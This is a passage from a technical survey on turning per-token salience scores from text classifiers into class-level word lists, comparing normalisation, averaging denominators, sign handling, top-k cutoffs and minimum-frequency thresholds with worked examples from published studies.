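Dividing each text's scores by their L2 norm has the side effect of lowering the scores of tokens in long texts. If all the tokens in a 25-token text have equal scores, each gets 1/√25 = 0.20 after scaling. In a 400-token text, each gets 1/√400 = 0.05. A word that occurs mainly in short texts can therefore score four times as high as one that occurs mainly in long texts. The effect is weaker when one token dominates. If the top token scores 1 and every other token scores 0.05, scaling gives the top token 0.97 in the short text and 0.71 in the long one.

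The order of selecting and scaling matters. Ebert and colleagues keep the top five tokens of each comment and then scale those tokens' scores, so five equal scores become 0.45 each, regardless of the comment's length. Rönnqvist and colleagues scale the scores of all the tokens and then keep the top 20 words, so the text's length still affects the scores.

Scaling also gives a document the same influence as any other even if no word in it mattered much and its scores are mostly noise. Wang and colleagues instead multiply each score by the probability of the predicted label, so confident predictions count for more. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) combines scores for named regions of photographs, such as a dog's eyes, by ranking the regions within each picture and averaging the ranks. This makes scaling less necessary,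 but it discards the size of the gaps between scores.

### Two denominators

Each word now has one score for each document that contains it. Let S be the sum of a word's scores over all the documents of the class, treating every score as positive for now. The simplest formulas are these:

| Formula | Calculation | Assumption about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | S | A word matters more if it occurs more often |
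| LIME's global importance | √S | The same |
| Document mean | S / number of documents in the class | The same |
| Occurrence mean | S / number of times the word occurs | Frequency is irrelevant, and a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs |

All four also assume that a higher score means a larger effect, even when the scores come from different documents. Van der Linden and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable within one document but less certain across documents.

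An invented example shows how much the formulas can differ. A classifier labels 100 comments toxic. Four words occur in these comments. Each appears at most once per comment and always has the same score.

| Word | Comments containing it | Score in each | Sum | Square root of sum | Document mean | Occurrence mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 90 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.34 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| you | 80 | 0.16 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.128 | 0.16 |
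| idiot | 20 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 3.46 | 0.120 | 0.60 |
| zounds | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.90 |

The sum, its square root and the document mean all rank the words in the order "you", "idiot", "the", "zounds". The occurrence mean ranks them "zounds", "idiot", "you", "the", with "zounds" moving from last to first based on a single comment.

The document mean always ranks words exactly as the sum does, because it divides every total by the same number. Its advantage over the sum is that it allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. A total of 12 means more in a class of 100 documents than in a class of 1,000. When a word occurs at most once per document, the two averages have a simple relation:

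document mean = occurrence mean × share of documents that contain the word

For "idiot" this is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The document mean therefore favours common words, and "you" ranks first although its effect in any one comment is about a quarter as large as that of "idiot". The occurrence mean ignores how common a word is. In practice this favours rare words, because an average of one or two scores is more likely to be extreme than an average of hundreds. It therefore usually needs a minimum frequency threshold or some other correction.

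Real lists show the same tendencies. Van der Linden and colleagues listed the top ten words for each of eight newsgroups. LIME's formula placed some common words and punctuation marks in the top ten for several groups, but the occurrence mean did not. Ebert and colleagues used the document mean to choose their toxic vocabulary. Its ten words occurred 475 times in the toxic test comments, compared with 279 for the ten words with the highest PMI.

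The square root in LIME's formula doesn't change the ranking of words, but it can change which documents Ribeiro and colleagues choose for a person to read. They look for a set of documents whose words have the highest total importance. "You" is 14 times as important as "zounds" using the sum alone, but less than four times as important after taking the square root, so less important words have more influence on the choice.

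*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) describes LIME's formula differently, as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That would change the ranking, putting "idiot" first with 2.68, followed by "you" with 1.43, "zounds" with 0.90 and "the" with 0.19. A developer who reads that a list uses "LIME importance" should check which formula was used.

### Which average did a paper use?

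Papers are not always clear about the denominator. Wang and colleagues give two different ones. In the text of their paper, they divide each word's total by the number of tokens in the whole collection, which is the same for every word, so the ranking matches that of the sum. In their printed algorithm, they average the scores of each word's occurrences, which is the occurrence mean. For the invented comments, the formula in the text would put "you" first and the algorithm would put "zounds" first. They probably ran the algorithm, because they report that some tokens with very few occurrences got very high scores by accident, and then add a penalty for low frequency. Dividing by one large constant would have made such scores much less likely.

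Rönnqvist and colleagues write only that they average the scores for each word and class, but their results show that they use the occurrence mean. "Bundesliga", the name of a German football league, has a score of 0.36 for narrative texts. Scaling to unit length means that no token can score above 1, so a document mean of 0.36 would require the word to appear in at least roughly a third of all narrative web texts, which is implausible.

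A third option, used by Van der Linden and colleagues, is to divide by the number of documents in which a word's score is not zero. LIME usually limits how many words an explanation can contain and gives all other words a score of zero. Suppose a word occurs in 80 documents but appears in the explanations of only five, with a weight of 0.50 each time. Its average is 0.50 over the non-zero scores but 0.03 over all 80 documents.

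NormLime, the formula that Ahern and colleagues propose, also averages over the explanations that use a word. Before averaging, it multiplies each weight by the word's share of the total weight in that explanation:

NormLime score = average of (weight × weight / sum of all weights in the explanation)

All weights here are absolute values. If the weights in every invented comment add up to 2, "zounds" scores 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.41 and "idiot" scores 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The ranking is the same as for the occurrence mean, but the ratio between the two scores grows from 1.5 to 2.25, so this method favors a rare word with one high score even more than the occurrence mean does.

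Ahern and colleagues tested NormLime on images of handwritten digits by asking people to choose the picture that best highlighted the pixels distinguishing one digit from the others. In 83 completed surveys, NormLime received 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient methods 151 and 132. This is weak evidence for using NormLime on text. Every pixel position exists in every image, so the test has no equivalent of a word that occurs in only one document. People may also prefer a picture that does not reflect what the model uses.

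Hinns and Martens face the same choice with images, since a photograph may not contain a given region. Their "relative" aggregation averages a region's scores over only the pictures that contain it, while their "absolute" aggregation averages over all pictures and counts zero where the region is missing. They warn that the absolute version can hide rare cases. This matters for finding shortcuts, which may affect only part of a class. In one well-known photo collection, about 20% of the training pictures of horses had a watermark, and image classifiers learned to rely on it. Counting zeros for the other pictures would cut the watermark's average by about four-fifths.

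They also found that six salience methods largely agreed about which parts of a chihuahua mattered, but they caution that this agreement can mislead. They ranked missing regions last by default, so frequently detected regions ranked higher whichever method produced the scores. The document mean carries the same risk for words. Two salience methods may produce similar lists partly because both depend on the same word counts.

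Hinns and Martens therefore add the relative average and the number of pictures containing each region to their diagrams. A class vocabulary can do the same without extra computation. An entry such as "idiot, 0.60 in 20 of 100 comments" gives the reader both averages, and a similar entry for "zounds" would show that its score depends on one comment. If the list must have a single order, the document mean suits a developer who wants to know which words the classifier mostly uses for a class. The occurrence mean, with some protection against rare words, is better for finding words that have a strong effect in a minority of texts.

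### Words that matter to several classes

The formulas so far look at one class at a time, so a word can rank high for every class. Van der Linden and colleagues propose a score that reduces the importance of such words, on the assumption that a word tells us more about the classifier when its influence is concentrated in one class. They calculate it in four steps:

1. For each class, take the square root of the word's total score there, and divide it by the sum of these roots over all the classes. This gives the word's share p in each class.
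2. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p log p. It is zero if one class has the whole share, and highest if all the classes have equal shares.
3. Turn the entropy into a weight, 1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min), where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.
4. Multiply the weight by √S for the class in question.

In the same invented example, suppose the classifier labels another 100 comments harmless. "The" has the same total in these comments as in the toxic ones. "You" occurs in 80 of them and scores 0.04 in each, for a total of 3.2. "Idiot" and "zounds" do not occur in any of them.

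| Word | Toxic total | Harmless total | Shares | Entropy | Weight | Score for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| you | 12.8 | 3.2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| idiot | 12.0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.46 |
| zounds | 0.9 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

"Idiot" now comes first, as most people would want in a toxic vocabulary, but "zounds" outranks "you". A word that occurs only once always has zero entropy, so it gets the full weight. Van der Linden and colleagues multiply by √S because entropy alone cannot separate such words.

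Taking absolute values causes a more serious problem. Suppose "idiot" also occurs in 20 comments that the classifier labels harmless, and scores −0.60 in each because it is evidence against that label. Its absolute total is then 12 in both classes, so its weight falls to zero. The formula treats "idiot" like "the", even though the classifier relies on it in the same way throughout. This is most likely to happen with two classes, where evidence for one is evidence against the other. It may be one reason the entropy-weighted score did better with twenty newsgroups than with two sentiment classes.

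Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, put the comparison with other classes into the denominator. They add up a word's attention weights over the training documents that the classifier assigns to a class, then divide by the word's frequency in the whole training set plus a smoothing constant γ:

score = attention in documents of the class / (occurrences in all training documents + γ)

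With the 200 invented comments as the training set and γ = 10, "idiot" gets 12.0/30 = 0.40 and "zounds" gets 0.9/11 = 0.08. "You" also gets about 0.08, because its 80 occurrences in harmless comments lower its score, and "the" gets 0.01. The constant γ keeps rare words from dominating the list. With γ = 0, "zounds" would return to first place with 0.90.

A linear classifier gives each word a fixed weight for a class. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* advises against ranking words by this weight alone, because a word may have a large weight but occur in very few documents. It instead multiplies the weight by the word's value in each document and adds the results over the documents in the class. This total is similar to the document mean, while ranking by weight alone is similar to using the occurrence mean.

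In this method, a word's value is its tf-idf, which is its relative frequency in the document times log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word). The logarithm gives little weight to words that occur in nearly every document. In the 200 invented comments, it is 0.11 for "the" and 2.30 for "idiot". This weighting removes much of the document mean's bias towards common words without comparing the classes directly.

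### When positive and negative scores cancel

With signed scores, the developer also has to decide whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose a classifier labels 20 reviews containing "funny" as negative. The word scores +0.40 in ten of them, in phrases such as "tries to be funny", and −0.40 in the other ten, where the reviewer admits that some scenes were funny. "Dull" scores +0.25 in each of 20 reviews. Taking absolute values after averaging gives "funny" a score of 0 and ranks it below "dull", while taking them before averaging gives it 0.40 and ranks it above.

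| Word | Mean of the absolute values | Absolute value of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.40 | 0 |
| dull | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"Funny" tops the list when absolute values are taken first, but disappears from it when the scores are averaged first. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) used both methods to choose which inputs a classifier needs, and found both effective. According to the paper, averaging first plays down inputs whose role varies between samples, while taking absolute values first finds the most active inputs. For a class vocabulary, averaging first is a good way to find words that consistently support the class, but it can miss other words the classifier relies on, such as "funny", which strongly affects all 20 reviews.

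Positive and negative scores can also cancel within a single document, when the developer adds up the scores of a word's fragments or of its repeated occurrences. Hinns and Martens use a similar cancellation deliberately. They average the pixel scores in each region before taking the absolute value, so regions with consistent signs rank higher than regions with mixed ones.

If a developer averages signed scores first and then ranks words by absolute value, the list can still include words that count against the class. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) ranks words this way for a classifier of utterances from group work. It averages each word's signed Shapley values within a class and takes the 20 words with the largest absolute averages. Some of these may count against the class, so the paper's table gives the signed averages and marks the positive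 ones separately.

Attention weights have no sign, but Wang and colleagues add one. They make each token's score positive if the classifier labels the review positive, and negative if it labels the review negative. The scores for "the" then cancel out, since it occurs in both kinds of review. The scores for "not" would also cancel out if the classifier gave it equal weight in both. The next step in their printed procedure is to normalise each word's average score and take its logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers. The procedure therefore can't rank both positive and negative words, which may explain why the top words they print for film reviews, including "terrific" and "heartfelt", are all favourable.

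*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* describes a better way to give attention weights a sign. The method masks a word throughout a patient's notes and checks whether the classifier's output moves towards or away from suspected HIV. The sign then reflects the effect of removing the word rather than the label of the document containing it.

Ghosh records each word's mean absolute score, mean signed score and number of occurrences. The top words for one of the bias detectors, ranked by mean absolute score, included "boasted", "bloated" and "dubious". They came from only 237 sentences, so most of them probably occurred only a few times, which a reader can check from the counts. For a word like "funny", separate totals for positive and negative scores would be even more useful. Totals of +4.0 and −4.0 would show that the word matters in both directions, and the developer could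 then read the two groups of reviews to find out what changes its effect.

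## How many top tokens to keep, per document and in the final list

Most developers discard the small scores in each document before averaging, and later cut the finished ranking to a readable length. Papers call both steps "top-k", which causes confusion. Ebert and colleagues use k for the number of tokens they keep from each comment, which they set to 5. Mor and colleagues search for the "top-k terms", where k is the length of the final list. Rönnqvist and colleagues use k for the minimum number of documents in which a word must occur.

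The per-document cutoff, n, is how many of each document's highest-scoring tokens go into the average. The list length, K, is how many words from the final ranking the developer shows or uses. The two can be set independently. For example, Rönnqvist and colleagues keep 20 words per document and evaluate lists of 100.

### What the per-document cutoff does

A long text usually has a few high scores and many near zero. Common words have a small score in almost every document, so their totals can still grow large. The per-document cutoff sets the low scores to zero, which removes most of this build-up. It works as a soft stop-word filter that, unlike a fixed list, keeps "not" in the texts where "not" matters.

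The per-document cutoff's effect on a word's average depends on the denominator. Suppose a class has 100 negative reviews. "Plot" occurs once in each, scoring 0.05 in 95 reviews and 0.60 in the other five. "Dull" occurs in 20 reviews and always scores 0.40. The cutoff removes all the scores of 0.05 and keeps the rest.

| Word | Document mean, all scores | Document mean, kept scores | Occurrence mean, all scores | Mean of kept occurrences only |
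|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 0.0775 | 0.03 | 0.0775 | 0.60 |
| dull | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the document mean, the cutoff has the effect the developer wants: "plot" was almost tied with "dull" and now falls well below it. But if the developer averages only the kept occurrences, "plot" rises from 0.0775 to 0.60 and takes first place, based on five reviews. Dividing by all the occurrences prevents this, and printing the count would at least reveal it.

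Something like this may have happened in the web-text lists. "To" is sixth on the list for how-to guides, with an average score of 0.24. Each document's scores have unit length, so such a common word could hardly average 0.24 over all its occurrences. The average probably includes only the occurrences that reached a document's top 20. Many of these may come from titles that begin "How to". That would be a sensible cue, but we could learn little from the score about "to" in the rest of the text.

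Keeping only the top words in each document can still let many stop words through. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, studied LayoutLMv3, a model that processes a document's text, layout and image together. They kept the top 1% of words in each document and counted how often each word made the cut. Stop words dominated the results for every class, which they suspect is largely because stop words are so frequent. A word that occurs thirty times on a page has thirty chances to make the cut, and a score just above the cutoff counts as much as the highest score on the page. The scores also included layout and image information, so a stop word could score well because of its position.

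### Places lost to marker tokens

BERT adds one marker token to the start of every text and another to the end, and both can have high salience scores. Ebert and colleagues print the top five tokens for each of 17 comments. Both markers appear in eight of these lists, and one marker appears in two more. For "dogs pee more than they poo", the top five are "pee", "dogs", "po" and the two markers. In another comment, the markers and a full stop take three of the five places, leaving only two for words.

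These comments are illustrations, not a random sample, so the overall share of lost places (18 of 85) may not hold for the whole dataset. Removing markers and unwanted punctuation before applying the cutoff is a simple fix in any case. If the developer removes them afterwards, the words they displaced are already gone, and an n of 5 may leave only 2 or 3 words.

### Evidence on the best cutoff

Ebert and colleagues compared n = 5 with no cutoff at all by grouping similar texts according to their salience scores. On film reviews with a planted two-token shortcut, both settings put all 227 planted examples into one group with nothing else in it. For the digit-heavy group of IMDB reviews described earlier, the results were:

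| Tokens kept | Share of the group that had ratings | Share of all rated reviews in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 98% | 50% |
| All | 99% | 52% |

The cutoff made almost no difference here. They preferred n = 5 only when looking for the comments most similar to a given one, because the tail of small scores interfered with the search.

This result may not carry over to averaging, because the grouping method, k-means, uses squared distances, which give small scores very little weight. Suppose a text has five scores of 0.40 and fifty of 0.05. The small scores make up 56% of the sum of the scores (2.5 of 4.5), but only 14% of the sum of the squares (0.125 of 0.925). A document mean doesn't square the scores, so the small ones could matter much more. Ebert and colleagues report that the cutoff didn't matter for their toxic vocabulary either, but their figures cover only the grouping.

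Keeping only the top tokens can have a larger effect in a related problem, finding the training documents responsible for something a language model has learned. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) scores each document by averaging the scores of its tokens. In one test, averaging all the tokens found 1% of the responsible documents, while averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens found 30%. For most of the methods tested, the cutoff brought only small gains unless it was combined with a change in the quantity being explained. These averages also score documents rather than words, so they show that lower-scoring tokens can swamp an average, but not how many tokens to keep for a class vocabulary.

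Rönnqvist and colleagues did search for the best n, trying values from 10 to 50. They judged the resulting lists of 100 words by three measures:

- **Intrinsic distinctiveness** is the share of a class's listed words that appear on no other class's list, averaged over the classes.
- **Coverage** is the share of a class's listed words that occur in a text of that class, averaged over the texts and then over the classes.
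- **Extrinsic distinctiveness** is (coverage − cross-coverage) / coverage, where cross-coverage is the share of the listed words that occur in texts of other classes.

For example, if how-to guides contain an average of 10 of the 100 words listed for their class, and other texts contain an average of 6, coverage is 10% and extrinsic distinctiveness is (10 − 6) / 10, or 40%.

The search varied two other settings at the same time. One was the minimum selection frequency, the share of 100 training runs in which a word had to be selected. The other was the probability above which the classifier assigned a class.

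| Setting | n | Minimum selection frequency | Probability threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best intrinsic distinctiveness | 50 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 85.43% |
| Best extrinsic distinctiveness | 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 58.98% |
| Best coverage | 30 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11.33% |
| Chosen compromise | 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 82.57%, 44.27% and 10.08% |

Most of these differences can't be attributed to n, because three settings change at once. But the top and bottom rows differ only in n, and raising it from 20 to 50 added about three percentage points of intrinsic distinctiveness. Rönnqvist and colleagues nevertheless chose 20, because maximising either kind of distinctiveness severely reduced coverage. So n = 20 is a reasonable compromise for their data, but it was not the best value for any of the three measures.

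A bigger problem with using these measures to choose n is that they describe where the words occur, not whether the classifier relies on them. The comparison with two simpler methods shows this. One took its list from support vector machines trained on the same random splits of the data. The other used no classifier and took the 100 words with the highest average tf-idf in each class.

| List | Intrinsic distinctiveness | Extrinsic distinctiveness | Coverage |
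|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R with Integrated Gradients | 82.57% | 44.27% | 10.08% |
| Support vector machines | 91.43% | 39.94% | 10.53% |
| tf-idf | 29.86% | 43.92% | 10.37% |

The tf-idf list almost matches the XLM-R list on extrinsic distinctiveness and slightly beats it on coverage, although it contains no information about any classifier. Rönnqvist and colleagues also tuned the XLM-R list's settings on these same measures, which gave that list an advantage.

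The words differ more between methods than the scores do. Names made up 14% of the XLM-R words, 6% of the support vector machines' words and 1% of the tf-idf words. For narrative texts, the XLM-R list begins with "bundesliga", "afp" and "nba", while the tf-idf list begins with "team", "week" and "game". Function words such as "to" still made up 12% of the XLM-R words and 16% of the words from each of the other methods, another sign that many uninformative words get past the cutoff.

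### Letting the scores set the cutoff

Keeping a fixed number of tokens, such as n = 5, keeps a quarter of a 20-token text but only about 1% of a 400-token text. Keeping a fixed percentage, as Saifullah and colleagues do, adjusts for length, but the number kept still doesn't depend on the scores. If only two tokens have high scores, n = 5 also keeps three that hardly matter. If the top eight have nearly equal scores, it drops three that score about as high as the five it keeps.

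Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, let the scores decide. Their rule keeps a token if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours and also higher than the average score in the text. Here is the rule applied to an invented review with an average score of 0.175:

| Token | the | film | was | really | dull | and | terribly | long |
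|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Kept? | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A fixed n of 4 would also keep "really" and "long", which the dynamic rule drops because each stands next to a higher-scoring word. This makes sense for highlighting passages, since one highlighted word is enough to draw a reader's attention to "terribly long". But in a class vocabulary, the rule would leave out a word that regularly follows a stronger one, even if that word had a large effect of its own. A developer could skip the comparison with neighbours and keep every token above the average, which here gives the same four words as n = 4.

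Kamp and colleagues tested the full rule on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they had trained to classify pairs of sentences as contradiction, entailment or neutral. People had marked about four important words per pair, and the rule kept between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens on average, depending on the salience method. They also measured how well six salience methods agreed on which tokens to keep. For gradient times input, the rule raised agreement by 0.10 compared with keeping one token and by 0.01 compared with keeping five, but it brought no improvement over keeping more than five.

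Agreement between methods can mislead, because any two methods agree more when both keep more tokens. On the scale Kamp and colleagues use, two selections with nothing in common score 0.5 and identical ones score 1. Random selections of 16% of the tokens score 0.54, and random selections of half the tokens would score about 0.67. A follow-up paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), therefore shuffles each method's scores within every text and checks whether the method agrees better with the other methods than with its own shuffled scores. With the original rule, Integrated Gradients failed this check, scoring 0.60 against its shuffled scores and 0.58 to 0.59 against the other methods.

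Negative scores pull the ordinary average down, so tokens with little influence can exceed it. They tried several replacements, including the median and the average plus one or two standard deviations. The best was the average of the positive scores alone. It kept 3.3 to 4.6 tokens per text, close to the human figure, and all six methods passed the shuffling test.

This is a sensible default for signed scores, but the evidence comes from one model and one dataset. The default is also based partly on the number of words people mark, but a classifier that uses a shortcut may rely on fewer or different words than a person would.

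Later work has not settled on dynamic cutoffs. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses a fixed n for each dataset, the average number of words that people marked: 3 for short film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for judgements of grammar. It discards negative scores before the cutoff. *ADAG* (2026) sets one threshold across many texts, so a text with no high scores may contribute no tokens. It uses the threshold to choose which tokens to highlight for a language model that describes another model's internal parts. A threshold based on percentiles produced better descriptions than one set at the k-th highest score. Neither paper tests its cutoff on a class vocabulary, so a developer should make the list with several values of n and see which of the top words change.

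### How long the final list should be

Many published lists have 10 to 20 words per class, because people can read them quickly.

Longer lists include weaker and less distinctive words. In the lists that Rönnqvist and colleagues printed for seven classes, 64 of the 70 words in the top tens (91%) appear in only one class's list. "Faq", "tips" and "blog" each appear in two. For the top 100, the figure is 83%. Ten or twenty words are therefore enough to see the clearest cues, while a list of 100 is more useful for automatic tests and for finding shortcuts that affect only a small part of a class.

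A word's absence from a short list of top tokens is poor evidence that the classifier ignores it. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) trained a classifier to sort French news articles into seven sections, such as sport and politics. Over a third of the articles came from *Le Monde*, so the classifier might have learned that newspaper's habits instead of the subjects. Sobhy added up Integrated Gradients scores over 199 articles and found that none of the top ten tokens for any section identified a publisher.

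But a search of the same articles for bylines, section headings and publishers' web addresses found only four instances. Tokens this rare could hardly reach the top ten when scores are summed, however strongly the classifier responded to them. A better test was to retrain the classifier with far fewer *Le Monde* articles. Its F1 score on four publishers absent from the training data was then 0.802, compared with 0.799 before.

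List length also affects how much overlap between two lists means. Two lists of K words chosen at random from 1,000 candidates share on average K/1,000 of their words, which is 1% for lists of 10, 10% for lists of 100 and 50% for lists of 500. An overlap of 50% is therefore strong agreement for lists of 10, but no more than chance would produce for lists of 500. Short lists are sensitive to small changes in rank, since one word moving from tenth to eleventh place can lower the overlap by ten percentage points. Reporting the overlap at several lengths, with the chance level for each, avoids both problems.

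### When neighbouring ranks mean nothing

Scores often fall steeply at the top of a list and then flatten out. On the web-text list for narrative, "playoff" scores 0.3075, "reuters" 0.3073, "uefa" 0.3065 and "zlatan" 0.3055. A different sample of documents could easily change their order.

The order of two words means little when their average scores differ by only 0.0002. As a rough calculation, suppose each word's scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.15. The developer would need about 4.5 million occurrences of each word for that gap to be twice its standard error. About 210 occurrences of each would be enough for the gap between "faq" (0.581) and "question" (0.551), the top two words for interactive discussion.

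Statisticians have developed more careful methods. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) compares features in pairs and gives each one a range of plausible ranks, such as 8th to 20th. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests whether the top K features are the right ones and whether they are in the right order. It applies these tests to LIME and to SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, because both rely on random sampling.

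Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) argue in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* that estimating every score and then sorting wastes most of the effort on features that will never reach the top. They also criticise Goldwasser and Hooker's approach for assuming that scores are normally distributed and independent, which is rarely true. Their own method trains many small models on random subsets of examples and features, averages each feature's rank, discards the lower-ranked half of the features, and repeats. Ten rounds of halving would reduce 30,000 words to 29, which the last round could compare closely.

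Training that many models is impractical with BERT, and the resulting ranks would describe all the models together, not the one classifier the developer wants to explain. The developer can still concentrate effort on the strongest candidates by making a first pass, then scoring more documents that contain the words ranked just above and below the list's cutoff. If the extra scores don't separate some of those words, the developer can mark them as tied.

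## Minimum frequency thresholds and the problem of rare words

In Mor and colleagues' experiments, the top ten words by occurrence mean for genuine toy reviews were "narrower", "tipping", "expanding", "mouths", "stains", "tone", "files", "obscure", "faint" and "health". It is hard to see why the spam classifier, here a DeBERTa model, would rely on "mouths" or "files", and such words rank high mainly because they are rare.

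### Why rare words rise to the top

An average of a few scores is unreliable. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent scores has a standard error of s/√n, which is roughly the typical size of its error. The table assumes a spread of 0.2 per score:

| Occurrences of each word | Standard error | Expected largest error among 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
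| 5 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The last column matters because a ranking picks out the largest averages, and with them the largest errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 10,000 should be about 3.85 standard errors. Suppose the classifier ignores 10,000 words that occur once each. The highest score among them would be about 0.77, and about 230 of them would score above 0.40. Those 230 would rank above a word with a true average of 0.40, however often that word occurred. If the irrelevant words occurred five times each, the chance that any of them scored above 0.40 would be only about 4%.

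The Anchors method makes the problem worse, because each occurrence of a word scores 1 if it is an anchor and 0 if it isn't. A word that occurs once, as an anchor, therefore has an average of 1, the highest possible. If irrelevant words become anchors by chance 3% of the time, about 150 of every 5,000 irrelevant words that occur only once will tie for first place.

Rare words may rank high for reasons other than chance. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) added up the gradients for each token's embedding over a training run and found that they were smaller for more frequent tokens. These gradients measure how changing an embedding affects the training error, not the output for a class, so they are only indirect evidence about salience scores. But if rare words tend to have higher salience, some would stay near the top of the ranking even with perfectly accurate averages.

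### Why the document mean needs less protection

The document mean averages a word's scores over all documents, counting zero for each document that lacks the word. If each document's scores are scaled to unit length, no score can exceed 1, so a word that appears in m of N documents has a mean of at most m/N. In a class of 1,000 comments, a word that appears in only one comment has a mean of at most 0.001, while a word that appears in 50 comments and scores 0.30 in each has a mean of 0.015.

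This limit is weaker in a small class. With 20 documents, a word that appears once could average 0.05. The limit disappears if the developer doesn't scale the scores, because one document with very large gradients can then lift a word to the top of the ranking.

Ebert and colleagues use the document mean and also require a word to occur at least 20 times in the training set. They apply this threshold to both their salience list and their PMI list. It probably matters more for the PMI list, because PMI does not adjust for how rare a word is.

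### Where to set the threshold

Published thresholds vary, and authors seldom explain the number they chose. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021), a comparison of salience methods, requires a word to occur at least five times, which makes its average score more stable. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, trained BERT to tell which of Sweden's two main parties a parliamentary speech came from, and dropped words found in two or fewer speeches. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied classifiers that detect dementia from transcribed speech, and set minimums for both a word's occurrences and the number of transcripts containing it.

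| Study | Minimum to keep a word | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rönnqvist and colleagues | 5 documents | 38,760 web texts |
| Mor and colleagues | 5 occurrences | 15,000 training reviews of toys, among others |
| Ebert and colleagues | 20 occurrences | Training set of Wikipedia comments |
| *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* | 5 occurrences | 2,000 sampled sentences, among others |
| Saynova and colleagues | 3 documents | 2,000 speeches |
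| Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde | 10 occurrences and an average of 5 transcripts | 48 transcripts |

The standard error gives a rough way to choose. To keep the luckiest of 10,000 irrelevant words below a score c, the threshold f has to satisfy:

f > (3.85 × s / c)²

With a spread of 0.2, a word needs 7 occurrences if the lowest score on the list is 0.30, 15 if it is 0.20, and 60 if it is 0.10. By this calculation, a threshold of 5 is enough only if the lowest score is above about 0.34. These figures are minimums, since real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and scores from the same document are not independent.

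A threshold can't make up for a poor salience method. With the same minimum of five occurrences, two of the methods in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* ranked "weird", "sad", "nice", "sweet" and "excellent" as the top five words for the SemEval dataset. Another method's top five were "in", "undertaker", "to", "fleetwood" and "excited".

It also matters what the developer counts. A single long post could contain a word 20 times, which satisfies a threshold of 20 occurrences but not one of five documents. A word can also occur in 30 documents overall but in only two of the class. The number that determines the noise is the number of separate documents whose scores go into the average, and several studies count something else:

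- Mor and colleagues count occurrences in the training set but score the test set, where a word that passes may occur only once.
- Rönnqvist and colleagues count documents in the whole corpus, but each training run scores only a third of them, so a word in five documents has, on average, fewer than two that can contribute. (Their 2021 paper drops words found in exactly five documents, while the 2022 version keeps them.)
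- Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde add up occurrences over five training runs that all use the same 48 test transcripts. A word in five transcripts therefore has at least 25 counted occurrences, so their minimum of 10 has no effect. The extra runs provide new scores for the same sentences, not new contexts. They also tried minimums of five occurrences and three transcripts, with similar results.

A fixed count is also a stricter threshold in a small collection than in a large one. Five documents are about 0.01% of Rönnqvist and colleagues' web texts but 10% of the dementia transcripts. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, uses a percentage instead. A medical code must appear in at least 1% of the patients correctly identified as having a disorder and in at least 1% of those correctly identified as having none.

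A percentage threshold ensures that the listed items are reasonably common, but it is a poor way to exclude noisy averages. In a class of 50 documents, a 1% threshold is less than one document and excludes nothing. In a class of 100,000, it is 1,000 documents, so it excludes words whose averages are already precise. The *BiPETE* rule also excludes any code that occurs only in patients with the disorder, though such a code could be the strongest evidence. It does so because the study ranks codes by the ratio of their averages in patients with and without the disorder.

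### Penalties that shrink with frequency

With a threshold of five, a word with four occurrences disappears while a word with five keeps its full score. A penalty avoids this jump. Wang and colleagues start from the logarithm of a word's importance and subtract a penalty that shrinks as the word's count grows:

adjusted score = log(importance) − λ / log(1 + count)

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting the penalty from the logarithm of a score is the same as multiplying the score by a fraction, so this penalty is easy to compare with others.

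Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, use a simpler formula for a BERT-type model that reads medical codes:

adjusted score = average score × max(0, 1 − k/n)

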